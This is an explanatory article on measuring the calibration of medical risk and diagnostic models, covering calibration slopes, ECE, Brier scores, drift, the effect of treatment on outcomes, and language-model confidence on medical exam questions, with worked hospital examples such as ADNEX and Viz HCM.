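To calculate the intercept, the analyst holds b at 1, and to calculate the slope, lets both numbers vary. The manual of CalibrationCurves, a free package on CRAN (the main archive for the statistics language R), gives both models and the code to run them. The slope in the example is about 0.86, with a now at −1.01. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, which is typical of overfitting, and a slope above 1 means that they are too timid. (A supplementary table in Van Calster and colleagues' 2024 guidance has these directions the wrong way round, but its main text is right.)

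In Innsbruck, the coronary artery disease model overestimated risk on average (calibration intercept −1.04), and its risk estimates were too extreme (calibration slope 0.63).

The intercept and slope can only describe a simple shift and stretch, so both can be perfect while the model is still wrong at many scores. Van Calster and colleagues demonstrated this in 2016 with simulated patients. In one simulation, two characteristics affected the risk jointly, but the model treated their effects as separate. On the 10,000 patients used for training, the intercept was exactly 0 and the slope exactly 1, yet a more flexible curve showed clear errors.

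Ordinary logistic regression always produces a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 on its own training data, so these values are not evidence of good calibration there. In other data, exact values are a reason for suspicion. *Development of a short-term prognostic model for hepatitis B-related acute-on-chronic liver failure* reports an intercept of 0.000 and a slope of 1.000 in an independent group of patients, and presents them as a sign of excellent calibration. Such figures would hardly ever occur by chance in new patients, so the model, or a correction to it, was probably also fitted to those patients.

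### Moderate calibration

A calibration plot has the score on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency of disease on the vertical axis. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal. The five groups in the example give the points (5, 2), (20, 10), (40, 22), (67, 40) and (90, 70), all below the diagonal.

Grouping is easy to understand, but the plot depends on where the boundaries fall, and patients with quite different scores can end up in one group. A smoothed curve avoids these boundaries. Loess, a common method, estimates the frequency of disease at each score from patients with similar scores, giving the most weight to the closest ones. The analyst still has to decide how much to smooth, and with few patients the curve can swing widely by chance, so a good plot includes a confidence band. It should also show how many patients received each score. Guo and colleagues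 point out that the standard diagram omits this, so readers can't tell whether a large gap affects many patients or only a few.

Several measures reduce the plot to one number. The most common in machine learning is the expected calibration error (ECE), which weights the gap in each group by the group's size:

ECE = sum over groups of (patients in the group ÷ all patients) × |mean score − observed frequency|

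In the example, each group holds a fifth of the patients, so the ECE is (0.03 + 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.27 + 0.20) ÷ 5, or 0.156. On average, the scores are 15.6 percentage points off. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap, here 0.27.

The integrated calibration index (ICI) does the same with the smoothed curve:

ICI = sum over patients of |score − frequency on the curve at that score| ÷ number of patients

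It is also about 0.16 in the example. *Graphical calibration curves and the integrated calibration index (ICI)* adds two related measures, E50 and E90. Half of the patients have an error no larger than E50, and 90% have one no larger than E90.

### The Brier score

The Brier score needs neither groups nor a curve, because it compares each patient's score with her own outcome, coded as 1 for disease and 0 for no disease:

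Brier score = sum over patients of (score − outcome)² ÷ number of patients

A score of 67% contributes 0.33², or 0.11, if the patient has cancer and 0.67², or 0.45, if she doesn't. Lower is better, and the average over all 1,000 patients is 0.177. When all patients in a group have the same score, the Brier score splits exactly into two parts:

Brier score = average of (score − observed frequency)² + average of observed frequency × (1 − observed frequency)

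The first part, 0.031, is miscalibration. The second part, 0.146, would remain even if the software reported the correct probabilities of 2%, 10%, 22%, 40% and 70%, because nobody can tell from the confidence score which patients in a group have cancer. Most of this software's Brier score is therefore unrelated to calibration.

The Brier score also depends on prevalence. Giving everyone the prevalence earns 0.205 in this hospital, but about 0.01 where one patient in a hundred has the disease. The scaled Brier score corrects for this:

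scaled Brier score = 1 − Brier score ÷ (prevalence × (1 − prevalence))

The scaled Brier score is 0 for a program that gives every patient the prevalence as their probability, and 1 for a program that predicts every outcome correctly with complete certainty. The lung software scores 0.13, and would score 0.29 if it reported the correct frequencies. Low values are normal in medicine. In simulations for their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues gave every patient the true probability, and the average scaled Brier score was only 0.16.

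### Strong calibration

Among the 200 patients who share our patient's score, 40% have cancer. If half of them smoke and half never smoked, that could mean 60% of the smokers and 20% of the never-smokers. A calibration plot can't reveal this difference, and even a score corrected to 40% would be wrong for both groups. Strong calibration rules this out by requiring the predicted risk to match the observed frequency for every combination of characteristics in the model.

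Van Calster and colleagues argued in 2016 that calibration for every combination of patient characteristics is "utopia". They simulated patients with four characteristics, each with three possible values, giving 81 combinations. One model exaggerated the effects of two characteristics and understated those of the other two. Its calibration curve was perfect, but the observed frequencies for individual combinations were above or below the predicted risks. A model of the correct form did better, but some errors remained with 10,000 patients for training and 10,000 for testing. They almost disappeared with 10 million for each.

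Strong calibration is harder to achieve in real conditions because nobody knows the right form of the model, patient characteristics can interact in many ways, and hospitals measure them with error. With a continuous measurement such as nodule diameter, almost every patient also has a unique combination of characteristics. The paper warns that developers who pursue strong calibration will build overly complex models that overfit, and recommends aiming for moderate calibration instead. It proves that a moderately calibrated model never leads to worse results on average than treating everybody or nobody, provided that doctors treat patients whose scores are above a threshold that correctly weighs benefit against harm.

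Among patients who share a score above the threshold, the frequency of disease is also above it, so treating them does more good than harm. When the shared score is below the threshold, the frequency is too, and treatment does more harm than good. Weak calibration does not guarantee this, because scores near the threshold may be wrong even when the intercept and slope are right.

### A real test: ADNEX in 894 women

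The 2024 guidance uses ADNEX, the model for ovarian tumours, as its running example. Its developers trained ADNEX on 5,909 women recruited between 1999 and 2012. The external validation, a test on patients from another place or time, included 894 women who were recruited between 2015 and 2019 and scheduled for surgery. Of these, 434 (49%) had a malignant tumour.

| Measure | Ideal | ADNEX | After recalibration |
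|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| O:E ratio | 1 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | 0 | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Calibration slope | 1 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.091 | 0.017 |
| ICI | 0 | 0.094 | 0.014 |
| Brier score | 0 | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Scaled Brier score | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The AUROC shows excellent ranking. The O:E ratio shows that malignant tumours were 23% more common than the scores implied, with 434 cases against a predicted total of about 353. The lung software erred in the opposite direction. The slope's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.83 to 1.05, so the spread of the scores was about right. The main fault was that the scores were too low throughout, which the calibration plot confirms with a curve almost entirely above the diagonal.

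An intercept of 0.81 means the actual odds are 2.25 times the predicted odds, so a score of 10% corresponds to a risk of about 20%. Since 10% is the usual threshold for the more extensive operation, some women who scored just below it had about twice the risk their doctors thought they were accepting.

Van Calster and colleagues then recalibrated the scores with the two-number logistic model. All the calibration measures in the table and both Brier scores improved, while the ranking, and so the AUROC, stayed the same. The O:E ratio, intercept and slope were guaranteed to be perfect because the correction was fitted to the same 894 women. Testing how well it works would require a new group of patients.

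At the 10% threshold, the original scores missed 20 malignant tumours. Based on the reported detection rates, the recalibrated scores missed 7, but they also put 269 women with benign tumours above the threshold, up from 164. That is about eight additional false alarms for each additional malignant tumour found. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine, so the change was slightly worthwhile by the doctors' own standard. Accuracy nevertheless fell from 79% to 69%, because it counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad, so a hospital that judged the correction by accuracy would have rejected it.

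### How ECE can mislead

Machine-learning studies usually calculate ECE from the answer confidence rather than the disease probability. If the lung software calls every score above 50% "malignant" and the rest "benign", the five groups look like this:

| Answer | Confidence | Share of answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 95% | 98% |
| Benign | 80% | 90% |
| Benign | 60% | 78% |
| Malignant | 67% | 40% |
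| Malignant | 90% | 70% |

The ECE depends on the number of groups, even when the software and patients stay the same. With ten groups of equal width (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), each row falls into its own group, and the ECE is still 0.156. With five groups, the patients at 67% and 80% fall together, as do those at 90% and 95%. Confidence is too low for the "benign" answers and too high for the "malignant" ones, so the errors partly cancel and the ECE drops to 0.104. With a single group, the ECE is 0.032, the difference between the average confidence (78.4%) and the share of answers that are correct (75.2%).

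*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes that groups can conceal opposite errors, and *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes expected calibration error (ECE) as biased and strongly dependent on the number of groups. But in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), which tested models that classify clinical conditions, ECE changed only moderately with the number of groups.

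How the answers are grouped matters little when all the errors go the same way, because they can't cancel. The ECE is then the difference between the average score and the overall frequency. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on questions about medical images. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, had an average confidence of 94% but got only 61% of the answers right, and its ECE was 0.340. Because most of the scores lay near 100%, leaving the other groups nearly empty, Byun and colleagues also calculated the ECE with equally many answers in each group and got 0.338.

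The choice between groups of equal width and groups of equal size becomes important once recalibration has removed the common error. For the mid-sized models' stated confidence on questions with fixed answers, the average calibration error after one method of recalibration was 0.038 with groups of equal width and 0.109 with groups of equal size. A study could report either figure as the calibration error.

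Chance also inflates ECE. Even with perfectly calibrated scores, the observed frequency in a group will differ a little from the mean score, and ECE counts every difference as an error, whatever its direction. In Van Calster and colleagues' simulations, the true probabilities had an average ECE of 0.033 in samples of 1,000 patients. An ECE of 0.03 in a study of that size is therefore compatible with perfect calibration. The recalibrated ADNEX scores had an ECE of 0.017, but the 95% confidence interval, calculated by resampling the women 1,000 times, ran from 0.019 to 0.050. The estimate lies below its own interval because each resampling adds more random variation, which raises ECE further.

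Using more groups leaves less room for errors to cancel but puts fewer patients in each group, so the result is noisier. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) notes that, without assumptions, no method can reliably estimate a squared-gap version of ECE from limited data. If every patient has a slightly different score, the data contain only one outcome per score, so any estimate has to assume that patients with similar scores have similar risks.

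ECE also doesn't show the direction of miscalibration. Van Calster and colleagues simulated one model whose probabilities were too high (O:E ratio 0.68) and another whose probabilities were too low (O:E ratio 1.94). The first would lead to too many operations and the second to too few, but their ECEs were 0.145 and 0.148. Real studies contain similar pairs. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* compared several models for hospital patients with schizophrenia. One had an ECE of 0.099 and a slope of 0.65, which means its scores were too extreme. Another had an ECE of 0.082 and a slope of 1.49, which means its scores were not extreme enough.

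A useless score can have an excellent ECE. Giving all 1,000 lung patients the prevalence of 28.8% produces an ECE of 0, against 0.156 for the software. But the software has the better Brier score, 0.177 against 0.205, because it separates high-risk from low-risk patients. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) similarly warns that where accuracy is high, a model that is always very confident in its answers can get a deceptively low ECE. If one patient in a hundred has the disease, a program that always reports "healthy, 99% confidence" has an ECE of 0 but misses every case.

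### Averages and subgroups

All of these measures describe the whole group of patients, which can hide differences between subgroups. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), which tested models on pulse signals from light sensors, criticizes ECE and every other average for this. The remedy is to draw separate plots for groups of patients who might differ, as Van Calster and colleagues did with ADNEX for patients before and after menopause. But each division leaves fewer patients per plot, so a hospital can examine only a few subgroups.

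Subgroups used to check calibration have to be defined by something known before the diagnosis, such as age, sex or type of scanner. Dividing patients by their final diagnosis doesn't test calibration, because even calibrated scores will appear wrong. If 10% of a group have cancer and the software gives everyone a score of 10%, its scores are calibrated for the group, but they will appear 90 percentage points too low for the patients with cancer and 10 points too high for the others.

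### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

Medical papers often report a p-value from the Hosmer-Lemeshow test. The test sorts patients into groups, usually ten, and compares the observed and expected number of cases in each group. The p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the model were perfectly calibrated. Many authors take a p-value above 0.05 as proof of good calibration. The liver failure paper does so with p-values of 0.68 and 0.52.

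A high p-value can mean that there were too few patients. If the hospital had tested the lung software on only 50 people, ten per group, and found 0, 1, 2, 4 and 7 cancers, the percentages would be almost the same as before, and 40% of patients with a score of 67% would still have cancer, but the p-value would be about 0.06. With 1,000 patients, it is practically zero. In a very large study, the test can reject a model for an error that no doctor would care about, such as a disease rate of 10.5% among 100,000 patients with a score of 10%.

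The Hosmer-Lemeshow test is very sensitive to sample size and doesn't measure how large the miscalibration is. For these reasons, *External validation of the Intensive Care National Audit & Research Centre (ICNARC)*, a study of Scottish intensive care units, supplemented it with a logistic calibration model. The test also doesn't show the direction of the miscalibration, and Van Calster and colleagues advise against using it at all.

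### Why two fields measure it differently

Statisticians who work on clinical models tend to report a calibration plot with the intercept and slope, while machine-learning researchers tend to report expected calibration error (ECE).

A clinical study usually evaluates one model for one disease, and someone has to decide whether doctors should use it. Calibration matters most near the decision threshold, and a calibration plot shows that region. The calibration intercept and slope also indicate what kind of correction the scores need. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the published version of Van Calster and colleagues' guidance, lists four essentials: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the scores of patients with and without the disease. The earlier version rates ECE and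 ICI as acceptable but not essential, because they do not show the nature or direction of the errors.

A machine-learning study may compare dozens of models that choose among a hundred categories, which would require too many plots for a reader to take in. Guo and colleagues adopted ECE because a single number is more convenient, though they acknowledged that no such number can be comprehensive. ECE also works for answer confidence, which doesn't refer to any one disease.

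For a hospital that is considering one product for one disease, the clinical habit of plotting calibration is clearly better. The hospital could tell from the lung software's ECE of 0.156 that something is wrong, but it would need the plot to see that 40% of patients sent to surgery with a score of "67%" have cancer. ECE is more defensible for comparing many models on the same patients, if the study states how it formed the groups and reports average confidence and accuracy. The Brier score is safer for such comparisons because the true probabilities give the best expected score.

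### What calibration leaves open for one patient

Suppose the hospital corrects its software, our patient's report now reads 40%, and 40% of patients with this score have cancer. Her own chance of cancer is not necessarily 40%, because she also belongs to other groups, which may have different cancer rates. Cancer might be present in 55% of former smokers with a 12-millimetre nodule, 30% of 62-year-old women with such a nodule, and 15% of patients whose nodule has not visibly changed in two years. Each figure could be perfectly calibrated, and the data do not determine which group is the right one for her. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem.

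This difficulty matters in practice because developers choose the group whenever they choose what to put into a model and how. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how much such choices affect a single patient's estimated risk. All their models used the same six characteristics to estimate whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They varied the type of model and its settings (33 versions), the way of measuring tumours and handling missing values (6 versions), and the hospital that supplied the training patients (Leuven, Rome or Malmö). They trained each of the 594 combinations on 100 random samples, giving 59,400 models, and applied them all to the same 100 women from Leuven.

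The table shows the width of the range that contained the middle 95% of each woman's estimated risks, averaged across the women, on a scale from 0 to 1. The larger training samples consisted of synthetic patients modelled on the real ones.

| Patients used to train each model | Only the training sample varies | All the choices vary |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 |

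More data almost eliminated the differences due to the training sample, which are the only ones an ordinary confidence interval measures, but hardly reduced the others. With 10,000 training patients, a typical woman's risk could be 10% according to one model and 49% according to another, and for one woman the range covered nearly the whole scale. On average, 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about whether a woman's risk was above the 10% threshold. The average AUROC was 0.93.

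However, part of the spread comes from models that a careful hospital would reject. The 59,400 models had AUROCs from 0.83 to 0.98, and some were badly calibrated for the women in Leuven. But Barreñada and colleagues never varied the six characteristics, and varying them would probably have increased the spread. *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions* (2025) also found that models with similar overall performance gave patients substantially different risks.

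A doctor normally sees the output of only one model, which doesn't show this variation. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* explains that most models return only a single estimate. Someone who tests a finished model can put a confidence band around its calibration curve, but usually can't estimate the uncertainty for a particular patient unless the developers release more information, such as the original data or many refitted versions of the model.

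Ralph Stern, a cardiologist at the University of Michigan, concludes that such models are suitable for developing policy but not for counselling individuals. Barreñada and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model can improve decisions across a population even if its estimates for individuals are very uncertain, and that this benefit is enough to justify using it. Two models may be equally useful overall and still recommend surgery for different women. Barreñada and colleagues still want doctors to acknowledge the uncertainty when they discuss risks with patients, and to use the model to inform the decision rather than determine it.

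The proof about moderate calibration supports their reply, because the proof concerns the average result of many decisions and doesn't require the score to be right for each patient. Stern's objection applies to the conversation with our patient. Her doctor can truthfully tell her that 40 of every 100 patients with her score have cancer, but should add that another well-tested program might have placed her in a different group.

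## Image and record models at new hospitals and in daily use

A hospital considering a diagnostic product can look for published evidence that the product's scores are calibrated, but most studies of medical AI don't include any.

### How often studies and regulators report calibration

Reviewers in several branches of medicine have counted the studies that check calibration. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* covers AI models for kidney disease, and *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* covers models for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. In *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, Sulaimanov, Sanlier and colleagues (2026) examined research from 2025 on brain and spine scans. Whittle, Legha and colleagues examined cancer models published in June and July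 2023 in *Reporting of external validation studies needs improvement* (2026).

| Subject | Studies | Studies that report calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | 169 | 12 (7%) |
| Brain and spine scans | 91 | 28 (31%) |
| Sepsis in intensive care | 75 | 38 (51%) |
| Cancer, external validations only | 89 | 57 (64%) |

The cancer figure looks best partly because it excludes most studies of cancer models. Whittle and colleagues found 287 such studies, and only 89 included an external validation. Of all 287, 20% checked calibration on data that the developers had not used to build the model. In 78 of the 89, the researchers were testing a model they had just developed. Three studies only tested an existing model, which is the kind of evidence a hospital needs most.

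The 31% for brain and spine scans is probably too high for that field. Sulaimanov and colleagues searched for articles that mentioned bias, external validation, generalizability, reproducibility or data leakage, so they mostly found studies by researchers already thinking about such problems. Of the 91 studies, 69 tested their model on outside patients, but only 21 checked its calibration on them.

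Some of the lowest rates of reporting calibration are in radiomics, which converts a scan into measurements of shape and texture and feeds them to a model. *Why Radiomics Rarely Reaches the Clinic* cites two groups of studies, one on throat cancers caused by a virus and one on a genetic marker in brain tumours. In the first group, 5% of studies reported calibration statistics and 89% reported discrimination or accuracy. In the second, the figures were 8% and 100%. *CT-Based Peritumoral and Perirenal Fat Radiomics in Renal Cell Carcinoma* found that, of 25 studies, 10 printed a calibration curve but none gave an intercept, a slope or an O:E ratio, so nobody could pool their results. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (2025) found that 3.3% of classification papers at MICCAI 2023, a leading technical conference on medical imaging, reported the ECE.

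Products on the market are no easier to check. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed the public documents for all 903 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed by August 2024. About three-quarters were for radiology. Nearly all had reached the market through a procedure that requires the company to show that its device is equivalent to an existing one, which doesn't necessarily require a clinical study. The documents reported a clinical study for 505 devices. Of these, 82 had a reported AUROC and 183 had a reported figure for the share of diseased patients detected. Windecker and colleagues did not record calibration. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that complete figures for detection and false alarms were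 disclosed for fewer than a fifth of the 168 devices authorised in 2024.

These counts mean that a hospital usually can't find out from the literature whether a model is well calibrated, and that the studies that do check calibration may not be typical. They don't show that the models with unreported calibration are badly calibrated.

### Two validations on new patients

The coronary artery disease model that overestimated risk in Innsbruck is a logistic regression that estimates the chance of obstructed heart arteries in people with stable chest pain and no earlier diagnosis. Its developers used data on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres. The Innsbruck test included 4,888 patients and found a modest AUROC of 0.69.

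The calibration intercept was −1.04, so the actual odds of disease were about 0.35 times the odds the model gave. For an intercept that low, the model's predicted probabilities must have averaged roughly two-thirds across the patients in Innsbruck. Under the prevalence formula, the rise in prevalence from 31% to 44% should instead have multiplied the odds by 1.75. For a patient with a score of 67%, the formula gives a 78% chance of disease, while the measured intercept gives about 42%.

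Something other than prevalence must therefore have differed between the two groups. The slope was 0.63, so a difference between two patients that tripled the odds of disease in the model only doubled them in Innsbruck. The more likely reason seems to be that the characteristics in the model carried less information in Innsbruck. Doctors there may have recorded symptoms differently, or sent patients for testing for reasons that the model didn't include. Overfitting can also cause a low slope, but it seems less likely because the developers had about 1,760 patients with the disease, which should be plenty for a logistic regression.

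The data can't settle which explanation is right, because two groups of hospitals differ in many ways at once. Van Calster and colleagues show in their 2019 article that re-estimating the weight of every characteristic from the Innsbruck patients improved the calibration, but this doesn't explain why the original model was miscalibrated.

In the British comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, NICE Framingham selected nearly twice as many men for treatment as QRISK2. This result is easier to interpret because both models scored the same people, so the difference must come from the models rather than the patients, records or treatments.

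It is less clear how much of NICE Framingham's overestimation comes from the model itself. Some of these people presumably took cholesterol-lowering drugs during the ten years, which would have prevented some of the heart attacks and strokes that the models predicted. The observed rates therefore reflect the treatment of the time, and a model that was accurate for untreated people would predict higher rates than those observed.

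### An ECG score in two American hospitals

Viz HCM, an FDA-cleared algorithm from Viz.ai, analyzes electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, for signs of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. This abnormal thickening of the heart muscle can cause sudden death. About one person in 200 has the disease, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Algorithm Can Help Identify High-Risk Heart Patients*, and many don't know it. The algorithm gives each ECG a score from 0 to 1.

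Cleveland Clinic, a large hospital in Ohio, introduced the algorithm in February 2024 and ran it on every adult's ECG at its main campus. Its article *AI-Enhanced ECG Analysis Shows Strong Accuracy in Detecting Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* describes the results for the first 45,873 patients, leaving out those with pacemakers. The researchers tried three cut-offs, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, which the article calls probability thresholds. The algorithm scored 1,265 patients at 0.85 or higher. If the scores were probabilities, at least 1,075 of them would have had the disease, but only 574 did.

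| Score | Patients | Patients with the disease | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or higher | about 470 | about 290 | about 60% |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | about 400 | about 170 | about 43% |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | about 400 | about 115 | about 29% |
| **All from 0.85** | **1,265** | **574** | **45%** |

The last row holds the hospital's own counts. The other rows come from the detection and false-alarm rates it reported for each cut-off. The hospital rounded those rates, so the figures in these rows could be off by several percentage points. The ranking is good, since the disease is about twice as common in the top band as in the lowest. But in every band, the disease rate is at least 35 percentage points lower than the score would imply.

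Even 45% is far too high for patients not yet diagnosed, whom the algorithm is meant to find. Of the 574 flagged patients with the disease, 511 already had the diagnosis before the algorithm analyzed their ECG. Among the 754 flagged patients without an earlier diagnosis, 63 (8%) turned out to have it. A doctor who gets an alert about a patient with no history of the disease should therefore start from 8%, rather than from the score or the overall 45%. The false alarms included patients with high blood pressure or a narrowed aortic valve, which can also thicken the heart muscle.

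An earlier test of the same company's algorithm gave a much better result. *Advanced Diagnosis of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy with AI-ECG* reported that 94% of patients with a positive result had the disease, but more than half of all patients in the study had it. By the prevalence formula, that 94% becomes at most about 7% in the general population. The researchers themselves expected a figure below 94% there. The 7% is close to what Cleveland Clinic found among its undiagnosed patients, but the two studies differed in their patients and probably in their cut-offs, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

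Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, tried to convert Viz HCM's scores into probabilities. Its researchers ran the algorithm on nearly 71,000 patients who had an ECG between March 2023 and January 2024, and it flagged 1,522 of them. Cardiologists then reviewed the flagged patients' records and scans to establish who had hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. The researchers used these diagnoses to fit a logistic regression that converts a score into a probability, and published the study in *NEJM AI* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Calibration of AI Algorithm Scores Can Help Identify High-Risk Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy Patients*, a doctor can now tell a patient that she has "about a 60 percent chance" of the disease, whereas previously the software only flagged her as high-risk.

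According to the hospital, the converted scores accurately estimated the chance of disease. This is an improvement over an unexplained alert, and it shows that a hospital can convert the scores itself for a product it didn't build. But we would expect good agreement if the researchers checked the conversion on the same patients they had used to fit it. The 60% also depends on who was in the sample. If many of the flagged patients already had a diagnosis, as in Cleveland, the figure would be too high for someone who has just received her first alert. Viz.ai sponsored the study, and its corresponding author is a paid consultant for the company. The researchers say it remains to be shown whether the method works elsewhere, and they warn against using a low converted score to drop flagged patients from review.

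Neither study provides much information about low scores. At Cleveland Clinic, the algorithm detected 100% of cases at the 0.85 cut-off because the researchers counted only the cases among flagged patients. They counted anyone with undiagnosed disease and a score of 0.6 as healthy. Mount Sinai's conversion likewise covers only flagged patients. To draw the rest of the calibration curve, a hospital would have to scan the hearts of some patients whom the algorithm didn't flag.

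Even that may not be enough when a disease is rare. In *Reply*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) discuss their test of another ECG algorithm, which screened people without symptoms for a weakly pumping heart. They found 32 cases, or 0.054% of the group, which implies that they screened nearly 60,000 people. They concluded that 32 cases were too few for a useful estimate of the calibration slope. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve. At the rate Lee, Kwon and colleagues found, reaching 200 cases would take about 370,000 people.

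### Changes in equipment, patients and treatment

A score that was calibrated last year may not be calibrated now. Researchers call this drift. Windecker and colleagues distinguish changes in the patients from changes in the equipment that records the data.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that an AI product would have recalled 48.3% of women in a British breast screening programme for further tests at the cut-off the vendor had set in advance. With a cut-off chosen from the programme's own data, the figure fell to 13.0%. After the mammography machines received a software upgrade, the recall rate roughly tripled, to about 39%. The programme needed a separate cut-off for each version of the machines' software.

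The review calls the adjustment "local calibration", but the programme changed only the cut-off. Nobody checked whether women with a given score had cancer as often as the score implied. The result is still relevant to calibration, because upgrading the machines doesn't change how many women have cancer. If about the same number of cancers lay above the cut-off before and after the upgrade, the chance of cancer among the women above it fell to roughly a third of what it had been. Any table that converted scores into probabilities would have been wrong from the day of the upgrade.

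The cause was easy to identify here because the change happened suddenly, on a known date. The same review mentions two studies in which the calibration of AI risk scores differed between machines from different manufacturers. A hospital that replaces its scanners one at a time could therefore see its scores shift gradually, with no obvious date when the problem began.

Changes in patients and treatment tend to be slower still. Van Calster and colleagues cite models that predict whether in vitro fertilization (IVF) will lead to a birth. In the ten years before their article, European clinics began to transfer fewer embryos at a time, and better freezing techniques let them store more. A model trained on the older treatments predicts the success of a procedure that clinics no longer perform in the same way. Changes in referral habits can affect diagnostic models similarly. If family doctors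 start sending patients with smaller lung nodules to a clinic, cancer will become less common among its patients, and the software may not account for that.

A company can now agree with the FDA in advance on how it will modify an AI device after approval, and 16.7% of the devices authorised in 2024 had such a plan. These plans concern the company's changes to its own product, so one might not have covered the upgrade to a different machine that caused the British programme's problem.

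### When doctors act on the score

A model in daily use is also harder to check because doctors act on its predictions, and their actions can change the outcomes that the hospital later checks it against.

Suppose a model correctly predicts a 30% risk of a heart attack for a group of patients, and their doctors respond with a drug that lowers the risk to 20%. The hospital's records now show 20 heart attacks per 100 patients with a score of 30%, so the model looks badly calibrated because doctors acted on its score. If the hospital recalibrates the model on these records, the next patients of this kind will get a score of 20%. If doctors prescribe the drug only above a threshold of 25%, these patients will not receive it, and their risk will stay at 30%.

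The reverse can also happen, and is more dangerous. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a medical centre that gives radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. It then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, because their predicted survival is better. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn treatment from the patients who benefited from it.

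With invented numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the records might look like this:

| | Survival according to the model | Actual survival before, all treated | Actual survival after, only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| AUROC | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, but the AUROC rises because the gap between the two groups has widened. A centre that monitored only discrimination would conclude that the model had improved. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their simplest setting, every patient used to get the same treatment, and the new model adds one yes-or-no characteristic. If the treatment helps everyone to some degree and the centre reserves it for patients with good prospects, the AUROC always stays the same or rises.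 Doctors do make such decisions. The Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, for example, is meant to identify patients with a poor outlook so that doctors can spare them treatment that is unlikely to help.

A calibration check would have flagged the radiotherapy example, since only 20% of patients with a score of 40% now survive. But it would also have flagged the heart attack drug, which helped patients. A change in calibration after a model comes into use shows that outcomes or patients have changed, but someone still has to find out whether the change was for the better.

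Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model is useless for deciding on treatment if it is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it. The model gives each group of patients a fixed prediction. If that prediction matches the group's outcomes both before and after, the outcomes haven't changed, so decisions based on the model made no difference to them. But the model may still be useful if other outcomes matter too. For example, a model that predicts survival could let doctors withhold radiotherapy from patients who gain nothing from it. Survival would stay the same and the model would stay calibrated, but those patients would avoid the side effects.

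The argument applies to models that predict something doctors can still prevent. The problem is smaller for a disease that is already present. A biopsy doesn't change whether our patient's nodule is malignant, so software that reads lung scans can be calibrated both before and after hospitals start using it and still be very useful. Sepsis warnings fall between these two cases and are difficult to judge. When a patient receives antibiotics after an alert and never develops sepsis, the records don't show whether the alert was false or the treatment worked.

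Diagnostic scores do influence who gets tested, however. In the invented hospital with 1,000 lung patients, 4 of the 200 patients who scored 5% had cancer. Suppose doctors order biopsies only for patients who score above 10% and order no follow-up scans for the rest. The hospital's records would then show no cancers among the 200, and the software would seem to overestimate risk at low scores even more than it does. Anyone who recalibrated it from those records would lower the scores of four patients with undiagnosed cancer.

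## Tests of the confidence that language models report

Cleveland Clinic could compare Viz HCM's scores with the diagnoses of thousands of patients. Researchers seldom have such data for language models, so they mostly use exam questions and published teaching cases whose right answers are already settled. These tests usually measure answer confidence, and the AUROC has a slightly different meaning in them. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

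### Exam questions

*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical exams, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered a question, then rated its certainty from 0 to 100 in response to a second prompt that repeated the question and the model's answer.

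| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE of a model that always reports 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

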